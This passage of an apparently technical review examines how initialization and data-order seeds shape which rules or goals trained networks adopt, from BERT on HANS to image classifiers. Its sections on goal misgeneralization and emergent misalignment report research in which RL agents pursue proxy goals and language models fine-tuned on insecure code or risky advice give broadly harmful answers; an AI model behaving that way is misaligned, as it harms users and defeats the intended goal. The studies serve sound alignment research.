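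A few studies vary only one source. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, where the data order was accidentally kept fixed, standard deviations on the benchmarks ranged from 0.001 to 0.011 for a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper treats these as lower limits on the full variation, which is right on average, though any estimate from three runs can be too high. *A Lightweight Framework for Trigger-Guided LoRA-Based Self-Adaptation in LLMs* (2025) instead reshuffled the data with several seeds, and reports no significant effect on its method's performance. The two studies use different models and tasks, so their results can't be compared.

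Most studies vary data order and weight initialization together, through one seed, and find effects large enough to mislead. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) trained adapters with seed 42 on four training sets of increasing size, and the results improved by 14 test items out of 1,000. With three fresh seeds, the average changed by one item. Two runs that differed only in the seed disagreed on 16 to 32 of the 1,000 predictions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), where one seed sets both the adapter's random matrix and the shuffle, found that the variation between training runs was about twice the error bar researchers usually quote.

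Some fine-tuning runs still fail outright. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) flipped 40% of the training labels and fine-tuned LLaMA-2 with three seeds. One run was unharmed, one lost 11% and one collapsed. The study describes the model as close to a critical threshold, where the seed can determine whether a run succeeds or fails, much as it could for BERT on RTE.

When a single seed sets both the initialization and the data order, it is easy to attribute variation to the wrong one. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) trained adapters of five sizes on a 60-million-parameter model that turns questions into database queries. Over three seeds, the standard deviation fell from 0.063 for the smallest adapter to 0.013 for the largest, and the paper suggests that small adapters are sensitive to initialization. But seed 42 gave the best score at all five sizes and in full fine-tuning.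 If the six results were independent, one seed would come first in all of them about once in 243 times. Adapters of different sizes have differently shaped matrices, and full fine-tuning uses no adapter, so a lucky starting matrix is unlikely to explain all six results. A favourable data order would fit the pattern better, as would anything else the seed controlled in all six settings.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) found no such carry-over between LoRA and full fine-tuning. It trained a classifier of unsafe prompts with both methods, using the same 15 seeds, so that each seed gave both methods the same initialization and batch order. Across seeds, the scores under the two methods correlated at −0.36. With 15 seeds, that is compatible with no relation, and it provides no evidence that some data orders help both methods.

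The random start of an adapter can also change the learned weights greatly while barely changing the model's behaviour. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compared adapters from 15 seeds, trained to predict brain activity. The weight changes from any two seeds were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.026, because the change B·A can only combine the rows of A, and A moves little from its random start. Yet the adapters computed nearly the same function, and swapping in the output layer trained with another seed's adapter lowered the score by only 0.0012. Comparing only the weights would therefore greatly overstate the effect of initialization on the predictions.

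*TALAN* (2026) takes the first step towards a crossed design by resetting the random seed immediately before creating each adapter, so that a new method and its baseline start from the same adapter weights. Adding a separate seed for the shuffle, which the Hugging Face library already offers, would make it possible to pair every initialization with every data order.

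## Which rule or goal a model adopts when training data allow several

Most of the BERT experiments above measured accuracy on ordinary test data, which can't show which rule a model follows when several fit the training examples. A few research groups have trained many copies of one model and tested each copy on inputs where the candidate rules give different answers. In these experiments almost every copy learns the training task well, so failed runs explain little of the variation between copies.

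### A hundred models with the same test score

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned a BERT model 100 times on MNLI. Each MNLI example consists of two sentences, and the model decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the new output layer and in the order of the training examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI examples. On average, two copies chose the same label 93.1% of the time.

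The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose models that rely on shortcuts. One such shortcut, lexical overlap, is to answer "implied" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. This shortcut fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table shows accuracy on the pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Guessing would score 50%.

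| Type of sentence pair | Lowest of 100 copies | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 points |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 points |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |
| All five types | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 points |

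All copies answered the same test sentences, so the 50-point range in the last row reflects differences between the models. On passive pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", however, no copy was right more than 4% of the time. The seed had a large effect on some kinds of sentence and almost none on this one, which fits the idea that chance decides which rule a model adopts only where the training data and the model's biases favor the competing rules about equally.

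McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima that attract the models equally, which makes the choice among them "essentially arbitrary". They changed the starting weights and the data order together in every run, so they cannot tell how much each contributed. They mention luck in the initial weights when introducing the problem, but their experiment gives equal reason to suspect the data order. In the lean model, data order would have close to its full effect on a dataset as large as MNLI, because little of the order noise cancels. Testing that prediction would require a crossed design.

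### Strategies in separate basins

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined the same 100 models. They also fine-tuned BERT to recognize duplicate questions and ungrammatical sentences, using a single seed to set both the output layer's starting weights and the data order.

Their method compares two models by mixing their weights. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two finished models, then αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂ is a model on the straight line between them, for any α from 0 to 1. The barrier between the two is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds the weighted average of the losses at its ends:

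barrier = max over α of [L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − αL(θ₁) − (1 − α)L(θ₂)]

A high barrier means that the models lie in separate basins, regions of low loss separated by higher loss. Juneja and colleagues defined the distance between two models as the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between them, and grouped the models by that distance. They used only the loss on ordinary MNLI examples to form the groups, not HANS.

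The groups nevertheless corresponded to behaviour on HANS. Barriers were low between models that avoided the lexical-overlap shortcut, and also between models that relied on it, but high between the two kinds. The smaller group treated a sentence much like an unordered set of words. The larger group was sensitive to sentence structure but more likely to use another shortcut, which treats a sentence as implying every complete clause inside it. (By that shortcut, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" implies that the artist slept.) The duplicate-question models also fell into groups, which predicted how they handled sentences with reordered words.

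Sorting the 100 models by HANS score matches sorting them by basin only loosely, though *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the two as essentially equivalent. Within the group that did better on HANS, models near the boundary behaved a little more like the other group. The groups also differed in their performance on ordinary MNLI examples, so a standard test gave some indication of which strategy the models had adopted.

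Juneja and colleagues also tracked the duplicate-question models through fine-tuning. Models near the boundary between the two groups sometimes drifted into the larger group, whereas models near the centre of either group moved closer to that centre. This resembles the lean model, in which an early lead reinforces itself. A branching experiment could show when a model can no longer change basins.

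### When two grammar rules fit every question

The BERT models started from pretrained weights and trained on natural text, which makes it hard to know how strongly the data favoured each rule. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, controlled this by training small language models from scratch on artificial English. In their main task, the model turns a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb such as "does" to the front. A linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, while a hierarchical rule, which is correct in English, moves the main clause's auxiliary.

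Both rules give the same answer for every question in the training set. They differ on test sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the linear rule moves "doesn't" and the hierarchical rule moves "does". A model scores 100% on these sentences if it follows the hierarchical rule and 0% if it follows the linear rule.

The training set can also contain statements that the model only has to copy. Qin and colleagues found that these statements, rather than the seed, determined which rule the model learned. They trained models from 50 seeds on each version of the data. With no statements to copy, or only simple ones whose extra clauses come at the end, none of the 50 models learned the hierarchical rule. When every copied statement had a clause in the middle, as in the unicorn sentence, the models strongly favoured the hierarchical rule.

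The seed mattered when the copied statements were a mixture. With 10% simple sentences, for example, the runs that settled on a rule ended near either 0% or 100%, depending on the seed. Other runs never settled. Their accuracy on ordinary questions stayed perfect, but their accuracy on the test sentences kept rising and falling. Qin and colleagues measured this instability by saving each model every 2,000 steps and averaging the change between neighbouring checkpoints:

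TV = (1/T)·Σ|Acc_t − Acc_(t−1)|

Here Acc_t is the accuracy at checkpoint t and T is the number of checkpoints. Runs with low TV applied one rule consistently, and runs with higher TV tended to have final accuracies further from both 0% and 100%.

Seeds are harder to compare when a run's accuracy oscillates. If accuracy swings between 20% and 80%, the final score depends partly on when training stops. The variance between final scores then reflects both which rule each run learned and the point in the oscillation at which it stopped. Averaging each run's accuracy over its last several checkpoints would reduce the effect of timing.

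The variety of the training sentences also affected how much seeds differed. The copied statements all had a clause in the middle. When they had fewer than 5 distinct grammatical structures, the models memorized those structures, and results varied little between seeds. With 5 to 20 structures, results varied widely between seeds. With 50 or more, the models reliably learned the hierarchical rule. A study that uses only one dataset could therefore find a large seed effect or almost none. Qin and colleagues changed the starting weights and the data order together, so their results do not show which one determined the rule when seeds led to different rules.

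### Crossing the two seeds on bracket strings

One study of this kind did give each source its own seed. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* describes 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, that learned to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fit all the training strings:

- The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
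- The nesting rule also requires that no closing bracket comes before its opening partner.

Every training string satisfies both rules or neither, so the training data again fit both rules equally well. The out-of-distribution test used 1,000 strings such as "))((", which satisfy the counting rule but not the nesting rule. A model scores 100% if it rejects all of them, as the nesting rule requires, and 0% if it accepts them all.

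The researchers trained models with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and three strengths of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each update. For each of these 18 settings, they trained one model with each combination of 5 initialization seeds and 3 data-order seeds. They trained every model on the same 200,000 strings for five passes, and the data-order seed determined the shuffle for each pass. The models used no dropout, so the initialization seed did not also control a third source of randomness.

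All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings, but their answers on the test strings fell into clusters. Sixty-six models accepted every test string, as the counting rule does. Another 28 came close to the nesting rule and rejected at least 90% of the test strings, though only three rejected all of them. A third cluster of 18 models apparently learned neither rule for these strings. They accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket, and so rejected about 55% of the test strings. They did not use this shortcut on ordinary strings, where it would have failed on many examples. The researchers suspect that the models picked up the shortcut early in training and later learned to suppress it, but only on familiar inputs.

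To compare the two sources, the researchers picked three of the five initialization seeds at random. They then varied either the initialization seed or the data-order seed, kept everything else fixed, and measured the gap in test accuracy between the best and worst models. The gaps had similar distributions for the two sources. For both, a gap of at least 10 points was common and the largest was above 90 points. The researchers conclude that the two sources are equally influential.

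The ranges show that both seeds can affect which rule the model adopts. If the starting weights alone decided it, changing the data order at a fixed initialization would give a range close to zero. But the ranges are weak evidence that the two seeds have equal influence, because each range, like the standard deviations in the BERT grid, also includes the interaction between the seeds and any residual noise.

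A range over three seeds is also a crude measure. For bell-shaped outcomes, its average is about 1.7 standard deviations, but it varies from one set of three to the next by about half its own size. When runs end in one of two clusters, it mostly records whether all three landed in the same one. If a share p of runs follow the nesting rule, three runs include both rules with probability 3p(1 − p):

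| Share of runs that follow the nesting rule | Chance that three runs include both rules |
|---|---|
| 50% | 75% |
| 30% | 63% |
| 10% | 27% |
| 5% | 14% |

Even a setting that strongly favours one rule will therefore often produce a range near 100 points. The largest of several dozen ranges is even less informative about a typical setting.

The models themselves allow a better analysis, because each setting pairs all five initializations with all three data orders. Pooled over the 18 settings, the mean squares from the section on crossed designs would rest on 72 independent comparisons for initialization, 36 for data order and 144 for the interaction. The researchers have released all 270 models with their code and data, so anyone could calculate these mean squares. Because each pairing has only one run, the interaction mean square would again include the residual.

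Depth and weight decay had larger effects than either seed, while the number of heads had no significant effect. All 60 one-layer models trained with weight decay learned to count, and all 30 two-layer models with the strongest weight decay learned at least an approximate nesting rule. Changing a seed made no difference to the rule in these 90 models, a third of the total. Three-layer models varied most. A simple statistical model given only the depth, number of heads and weight decay ranked a nesting model above a non-nesting one 95% of the time when tested on models from the same mixture of settings. The seeds therefore seem to matter mainly in settings that don't strongly favor either rule, and a study that used only one-layer models with weight decay would have found no seed effect.

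Weight decay pushed one-layer and three-layer models towards the counting rule and two-layer models towards the nesting rule. Which rule is easier to learn therefore depends on the network, so even when the training data fit both rules equally well, one architecture can strongly favour one rule while another splits almost evenly between them.

Timing could explain some of the seed effect here too. Models that settled on the nesting rule often did so long after they had mastered ordinary strings, and only 53% of the models met the researchers' criterion for having settled on either rule before training ended. The rest might have scored differently with longer training.

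### Why reinforcement learning mixes the two sources

In all these experiments, the training examples exist before training begins, and the data-order seed fixes the sequence of minibatches B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on, whatever the weights are. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives rewards and learns from the results of its own actions. Its experience therefore depends on its weights:

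B_k = B(w_k, ξ_k)

where w_k stands for the weights before update k, and ξ_k for the random numbers that the environment and the agent's choice of actions use. A seed can fix ξ_k, but the experience still changes with the weights.

Suppose two agents have different starting weights but use the same random numbers, and at each step there is a 1% chance that the different weights lead them to different actions. After 100 steps, the probability that their actions have differed at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. From then on they may be in different places, and the same random numbers no longer produce the same events. An agent that happens to start with a preference for one part of a maze will also collect more experience there, which can strengthen the preference. The starting weights thus affect which examples the agent learns from as well as their order.

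A researcher can still cross initialization seeds with environment seeds, but agents with the same environment seed share random numbers without sharing data, so most of that seed's effect will probably appear as an interaction between the two seeds. The main effect of initialization includes the effects of the data that the starting weights led the agent to collect. If the environment seed generates a fixed set of game levels, however, agents with the same seed do share those levels, and the seed acts more like the choice of a training sample than like a data order.

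Training every agent on the same recorded experience would let researchers vary data order separately from weight initialization, by shuffling the recording. However, an agent trained this way gets no data on the consequences of its own mistakes, so the results might not carry over to agents that learn by acting.

This matters for goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. The best-known demonstrations are in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). One agent learned to play a game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. Another learned to reach an object in a maze. When it then had to choose between an object of the same colour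 and one of the same shape, it tended to choose the one of the same colour.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze to test how stable their preference between colour and shape is. The preference could change when an agent was retrained with only the seed changed, and a few seeds produced agents whose choices differed sharply from the rest. By contrast, the image classifiers that Scimeca and colleagues trained relied mostly on colour whatever the initialization. The maze results show that the seed can change which goal an agent adopts, but they do not show whether the starting weights or later random events in training are responsible, because the same seed controls both.

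### Emergent misalignment across seeds

Emergent misalignment is a similar problem in language models. Betley and colleagues (2025) first described it after they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Such training data fit at least two rules, writing insecure code when asked for code and behaving harmfully in general.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how reliably this happens in 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code with two seeds (100 and 200) and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. Another language model scored the answers to 240 prompts on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned. The table lists the models with a statistically significant gap for at least one seed. A positive number means the copy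 trained on insecure code behaved worse.

| Model | Gap with seed 100 | Gap with seed 200 | Significant with |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) | 3.06 | 4.42 | both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | both seeds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06 | seed 200 only |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29 | seed 200 only |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00 | seed 200 only |

Two of the 12 models showed the effect with both seeds, three with only one seed, and seven with neither. A study with a single seed could therefore have reported either all three of the models that varied as misaligned or none of them, depending on the seed.

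These counts are a weaker measure of the size of the seed effect than they seem, because a result can be significant with one seed and not with the other even if the two gaps do not differ significantly. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had a gap of 1.34 with seed 100, which was not significant, while a smaller gap of 1.02 for Qwen3-235B was. DeepSeek's scores were evidently noisier, so part of the difference between its two seeds could also be noise.

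Seed 200 produced the larger gap in all five models. If the seeds were interchangeable, one of them would produce the larger gap in all five about one time in sixteen, so this is only weak evidence of a common cause. If there is one, it is more likely to be the data order than the starting weights, as with the five adapter sizes in *How Small Can You Go?*. The experiment cannot settle this, because each model had only two runs and each run used a single seed number.

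The seeds also seem to affect when misalignment appears. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during the 40 or so updates of each run and looked for the last one without significant misalignment. For Qwen3-235B it came at step 24 with seed 100 and at step 12 with seed 200. For DeepSeek-V3.1 it came at step 8 with both. As with the grammar and bracket models, a difference in timing could therefore be mistaken for a difference in the rule. Schreiber and Goldstein found that model size predicted the effect (r = 0.67), and both consistent cases had more than 200 billion parameters. Like depth in the bracket experiments, size thus determines whether the seed can change the outcome.

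Some evidence also suggests that harmful and harmless solutions are not nearly tied for every model and dataset. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, hoping to find a solution that fitted the advice equally well without broad misalignment. No run had clearly better alignment at a similar or lower training loss. They also cite earlier work in which a model learned broad misalignment much more easily than the narrow behaviour alone. The BERT models, by contrast, reached similar accuracy with different strategies. However, the experiment varied the schedule rather than the seed, so a rare seed could still lead to narrow behaviour.

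Data order can appear to have a lasting effect for reasons unrelated to timing. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on blocks of harmful and sound financial advice. When a harmful block came first, about 40 sound examples restored the model's behaviour, and a further harmful block no longer made it misaligned. But the sound answers were much longer than the harmful ones. After the researchers made the lengths similar, the second harmful block made the model misaligned again, so the apparent protection had come from answer length. Changing the data-order seed would not produce such blocks, because random shuffling mixes the two kinds of advice throughout training.

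## Training from scratch with one source varied at a time

When a network trains from scratch, the initialization seed sets all of its starting weights, so if starting weights ever matter more than data order, the difference should show up here. Summers and Dinneen tested this with 100 runs per source, changing one seed at a time. They trained ResNet-14, a 14-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all small photographs in ten classes. Each run lasted 500 epochs and reached about 90% accuracy.

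| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Test images on which two models disagree | Gain from averaging two models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% | 1.82 |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% | 1.81 |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% | 1.83 |
| Rounding on the graphics processor | 0.22 | 10.5% | 1.76 |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% | 1.82 |
| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 | 10.6% | 1.82 |

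A new set of starting weights changed the finished model no more than a new order of the same images did. Each standard deviation has an error of 0.01 to 0.02, so they are consistent with a single value, and the values in the other two columns vary even less. Varying all four sources together barely increased the variation. If their effects had been independent and additive, the combined standard deviation would have been about 0.47.

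### One bit in one weight

The last row of the table comes from an attempt to explain the other rows. Summers and Dinneen looked for the smallest change that would still produce the full variation. They fixed every seed, switched off the rounding noise, and changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, for instance from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

In the first test, the accuracy of a network with one altered weight differed from the original's by 0.18 points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. Accuracy swings widely at that stage of training, and the gap later closed to about 0.1 points. But 100 such runs, each with a different weight altered, varied about as much as runs with entirely new starting weights.

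The proposed explanation is training instability. Any source that changes the weights, however slightly, ends up producing at least as much variation as the one-bit change. To see why the size of the first difference doesn't matter, suppose that the gap between two runs grows with each update until the networks are as different as two unrelated runs, and then stops growing. A one-bit change takes longer to reach that limit than a new set of starting weights does, but a run of some 49,000 updates is long enough for both.

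If this is right, neither seed has much of a main effect on these measures. A one-bit change nearly repeats the same pairing of starting weights and order, yet it produced about two thirds of the full variance in accuracy (with an error of about 12 percentage points) and nearly all of the disagreement. A crossed design would test this directly, but Summers and Dinneen judged that it would take too much compute. Their conclusions did hold when they fixed the other seeds at different values.

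### Networks that amplify less

The common level depends on the network. The table shows how often two models disagreed on a test image in several of the experiments. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and the other rows use CIFAR-10.

| Network | New starting weights | One bit changed | All sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.5% | 0.0% | 5.5% |
| One hidden layer, fully connected | 24.2% | 23.4% | 24.9% |
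| One hidden layer, convolutional | 12.5% | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| Small network on MNIST | 0.54% | 0.30% | 0.56% |
| ResNet-14 | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.7% |

In the linear model, the one-bit change altered no test prediction. Changing only the starting weights had a small effect, while varying all sources together had an effect eleven times as large. Most of that larger effect must have come from data order and augmentation, since rounding errors are about as small as the one-bit change. Without instability, the effect of the starting weights fades during training, and only the noise of the updates still causes variation.

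The one-bit change caused only about half of the usual disagreement in the convolutional network with one hidden layer and in the MNIST network. Summers and Dinneen suspect that this depends on the architecture, its capacity and how much it overfits.

Training ResNet-14 for between 50 and 2,000 epochs, lowering the learning rate, changing the momentum, switching to the Adam optimizer and limiting the size of the gradients all failed to reduce its instability. Widening the network reduced disagreement from 40.8% at an eighth of the original width to 3.8% at eight times the original width, but at every width a one-bit change caused nearly as much disagreement as all sources together. Wide networks were also more accurate, so they had fewer errors to disagree about.

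The instability also appeared in a small recurrent language model. Its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next word) had a standard deviation of 0.20 with new starting weights and 0.19 with one bit changed. That experiment did not vary the data order.

### What a spread in accuracy measures

Most of the spread in accuracy follows from the disagreement rate, so it is weak evidence about real differences between models. Jordan's formula for test-set luck, from the section on BERT, shows this. If a share pᵢ of runs get image i wrong, two independent runs differ in whether they get it right with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Let q be the average of that probability over n test images. If errors on different images are independent, the standard deviation of accuracy is

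√(q/(2n))

The disagreement rate is an upper limit on q, because two models can also disagree when both are wrong. Putting it into the formula gives the largest spread that independent errors could produce:

| Network | Disagreement | Largest spread from independent errors | Measured spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-14 | 10.7% | 0.23 points | 0.23 points |
| ResNet-18 | 4.7% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| VGG-11 | 6.6% | 0.18 | 0.20 |
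| Small network on MNIST | 0.54% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| ResNet-6 | 20.0% | 0.32 | 0.50 |

The measured values are for runs that differ only in their starting weights. Only the runs of ResNet-6, the smallest network, clearly differ in quality. In the larger networks, the models could be equally good on an unlimited test set and still show this much spread on 10,000 images. The near-equal standard deviations for initialization and data order therefore add little to the disagreement rates, which show that about one test image in ten gets a different answer in a different run.

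Neither number reveals which features the models use, and the experiments included no test in which two cues conflicted.

Averaging the predictions of several models removes much of the disagreement. Two averages of two separately trained ResNet-14 models each disagreed on 6.9% of images, and two averages of twenty models each disagreed on 2.0%. Summers and Dinneen got a similar benefit from a single run by raising and lowering the learning rate in five cycles and averaging the predictions of the networks saved at the end of each cycle. This reduced disagreement to 6.1% without extra training.

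### How quickly the sensitivity fades

The one-bit experiment changed the weights before training began. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested the effect of changing them later. They trained a network for t updates, copied it, added a small disturbance to one copy, and trained both copies to the end on the same minibatches with the same augmentation. They then measured the loss barrier between the copies, which is high if they ended in separate basins.

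Their main network was a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 updates. At the start of training, a disturbance of 0.01% of the size of the initial weights reliably produced a high barrier, and so did a disturbance to a single weight that was smaller than the hardware's rounding noise. The same disturbances produced much lower barriers when applied 0.5% of the way through training (about 125 updates, or a third of an epoch), while the learning rate was still rising. By halfway through, only a disturbance of 10% of the initial weights' size produced any barrier.

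Having hidden units in a different order would create a barrier even between two networks that compute the same function. Kwok and colleagues therefore matched the units of the two copies and measured the barriers again. The barriers did not shrink, and the copies' internal representations differed more after earlier and larger disturbances. Kwok and colleagues conclude from this that the networks compute different things.

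Their results support part of the common-level account. The curves showing how far two copies drift apart were nearly indistinguishable for disturbances of different sizes. The standard theory of small disturbances predicts that this drift grows exponentially, but it did not. The lean model earlier in this report has the same weakness because it assumes a constant growth rate.

A longer learning-rate warm-up and a wider, shallower network each made training more stable, but using both did not remove the sensitivity at the start. Adam made that sensitivity worse. The paper is inconsistent about batch size and weight decay. According to its main text, larger batches improve stability and weight decay reduces it, but an appendix states the opposite for both.

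Networks that start from pretrained weights are usually much more stable. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a fully pretrained ResNet-50 on a second set of photographs, disturbances of up to 1% left barriers of 0.01 or less. BERT was more sensitive, and on two of the five language tasks, the most heavily pretrained version had the highest barriers.

### Branching with a new data order

Disturbing the weights is an indirect way to study the effect of a seed. Frankle and colleagues used a more direct method in 2020, which Kwok and colleagues describe and repeat. It uses the branching design, but the copies differ in random augmentation as well as minibatch order, so it does not completely isolate the effect of order.

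Frankle and colleagues found that the copies reach different basins if they separate near the start of training, but the same basin if they separate after the first few epochs. In the repeat of this experiment, barriers were at least as high as after a single disturbance, which is expected because the copies are disturbed at every update instead of once.

Summers and Dinneen's branching experiment seems to show the opposite. Even when they began varying a seed only at epoch 50, a tenth of the way through training, the final accuracies varied nearly as much as when they varied it from the start. They concluded that the beginning of training is not particularly sensitive.

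The two findings can both be right, because a barrier and a spread in accuracy measure different things. Two networks in the same basin can still classify individual images differently, and Kwok and colleagues suggest this is why copies with no barrier between them still had somewhat different representations. The spread in accuracy is also less sensitive than disagreement, because it depends on the square root of the disagreement. If later branching cut the disagreement between ResNet-14 models from 10.7% to 8%, the accuracy spread would fall only from 0.23 to about 0.20 points, which is hard to detect with 100 runs.

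Training settings may explain some of the difference. In Summers and Dinneen's classifier experiments, the learning rate peaked at 0.40 and fell along a cosine curve, so at epoch 50 it was still about 98% of its peak, and each new minibatch could move the weights a long way. Kwok and colleagues used a peak of 0.1. The kind of disturbance does not explain the conflict with Frankle and colleagues, since both of those experiments gave the branches fresh noise until the end of training.

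In the previous section, fine-tuned BERT models in different basins followed different strategies. If networks trained from scratch behave the same way, the data order of the first epoch or so could determine which of several nearly tied features a network uses, while the order of later epochs only changes its answers to borderline images. The accuracy spread would then stay high long after the choice of feature was final. Testing this would require branching networks at several points in training and measuring barriers, disagreement and answers to conflicting cues on the same finished models.

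### Recent measurements on larger models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have repeated the measurement on generative models, varying one source at a time. The table gives the standard deviation when one source varies as a share of the standard deviation when all sources vary.

| Model | Measure | Runs per source | Starting weights alone | Data order alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-14 classifier (2021) | accuracy | 100 | 88% | 96% |
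| Language model, 300 million parameters (2025) | loss | 5 | 93% | 88% |
| Image generator (2026) | FID | 24–25 | 67% | 51% |

These are shares of the standard deviation, so they must be squared to give shares of the variance before they can be added. The two sources then add up to about 170% for the classifier and 160% for the language model. These totals exceed 100% because each source's share includes the interaction and the residual noise. For the image generator, the two sources add up to only about 70%. A third source, the noise in its training loss, brings the total to about 130%, and sampling error could explain the excess.

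The language model comes from *Pre-training under infinite compute*, which used five runs per source, too few to rank the two seeds, as the section on crossed designs showed. The models trained for 16 epochs on 200 million tokens (short pieces of text), or roughly 12,000 updates. The data-order seed set a single shuffle that every epoch reused, so any early imbalance recurred 15 times. Because the hardware reproduced each run exactly, the residual was probably close to zero, so interaction is the likely reason for the overlap.

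According to the curves fitted in the paper, a single 300-million-parameter model reaches a loss of about 3.60, and averaging the outputs of an unlimited number of them would lower it to 3.34. That reduction is about 30 times the standard deviation between single models. Averaging identical models would gain nothing, so models whose losses differ only in the third decimal place have evidently learned different things. Varying only the data order or only the starting weights gave most of the benefit of averaging, and varying the data order gave more.

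The paper explains the gain with an earlier theory by Allen-Zhu and Li that the data contain several features, each enough for most examples. A single network tends to learn only one of them, and separately trained networks learn different ones. This resembles a near tie between the features, but the lower loss of an average does not by itself show which features each model has learned.

The image generators of Dufour and colleagues behave differently from the classifiers. The noise in their training loss had the largest effect, at 77% of the full spread, followed by initialization and then data order. The difference between initialization and data order is not statistically significant. With 24 or 25 networks each, the larger standard deviation would have to be about 1.5 times the smaller to reach significance, and it was 1.33 times. The ranking also held under a different measure of image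 quality, but this is not independent evidence because that measure scored the same networks.

Data order may also have acted differently from the other two sources. Dufour and colleagues describe the order-only runs as mostly near-identical, with a few bad ones that look like training failures. In their appendix, however, they find no group of outliers in any condition.

Their repeat of one run with every seed fixed is the strongest evidence against a common level for all networks. Rounding differences did grow into different final weights, but they explain only about 1% of the variance in FID, compared with about 70% of the variance in accuracy for ResNet-14. The measure may be part of the reason. FID compares the statistics of 50,000 generated images with those of real ones, so changes to individual images largely cancel out, whereas a classifier's accuracy changes whenever a borderline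 image switches between correct and incorrect classification. The generators may also amplify small differences too slowly to reach the common level. The data cannot separate these explanations, but either way the starting weights and the data order caused far more variation in FID than instability alone would have.

More training did not bring the generators' FID scores closer together. Across four model sizes and every checkpoint from 200,000 to 2 million updates, the standard deviation across seeds stayed between about 0.7% and 2.1% of the average FID. The ranking of the seeds by image quality also kept changing. The ranking at 200,000 updates correlated with the final ranking at only 0.39 to 0.61, depending on the model size.

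### Group fairness, where data order dominates

In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) found that one source of variation clearly mattered more than the other. They studied why measures of fairness between groups vary so much from run to run, even when overall performance is stable. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 64 units to predict income, employment, or whether a person in a photograph is smiling, and measured fairness between women and men. Each run lasted 300 epochs with minibatches of 128, and all runs used the same split into training and test data.

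Their main measure was average odds. Let TPR be the share of true positives that the model labels positive, and FPR the share of true negatives that it wrongly labels positive. For groups 0 and 1,

average odds = ½·(|TPR₀ − TPR₁| + |FPR₀ − FPR₁|)

A value of zero means that the model makes both kinds of error equally often in the two groups.

Ganesh and colleagues trained 50 models varying only the starting weights, 50 varying only the data order, and 50 varying both. The range of average odds was as wide when only the data order varied as when both varied, but much narrower when only the starting weights varied.

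The one-at-a-time design gives a firmer answer here than it usually does, because the variance between runs with a fixed data order includes the main effect of initialization, the interaction and the residual noise. If that variance is small, all three are small, and the main effect of data order must account for nearly all the variation. The only gap in the argument is that the 50 runs shared one fixed order, which may by chance have produced unusually little variance.

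From epoch 100 to epoch 300, average odds, a measure of fairness, fluctuated from epoch to epoch. Runs with the same shuffles but different starting weights fluctuated in nearly the same way, with an average correlation of 0.94 between pairs. Runs with the same starting weights but different shuffles showed no meaningful correlation. The model's fairness at any moment depended mostly on the minibatches it had just seen, regardless of its earlier training.

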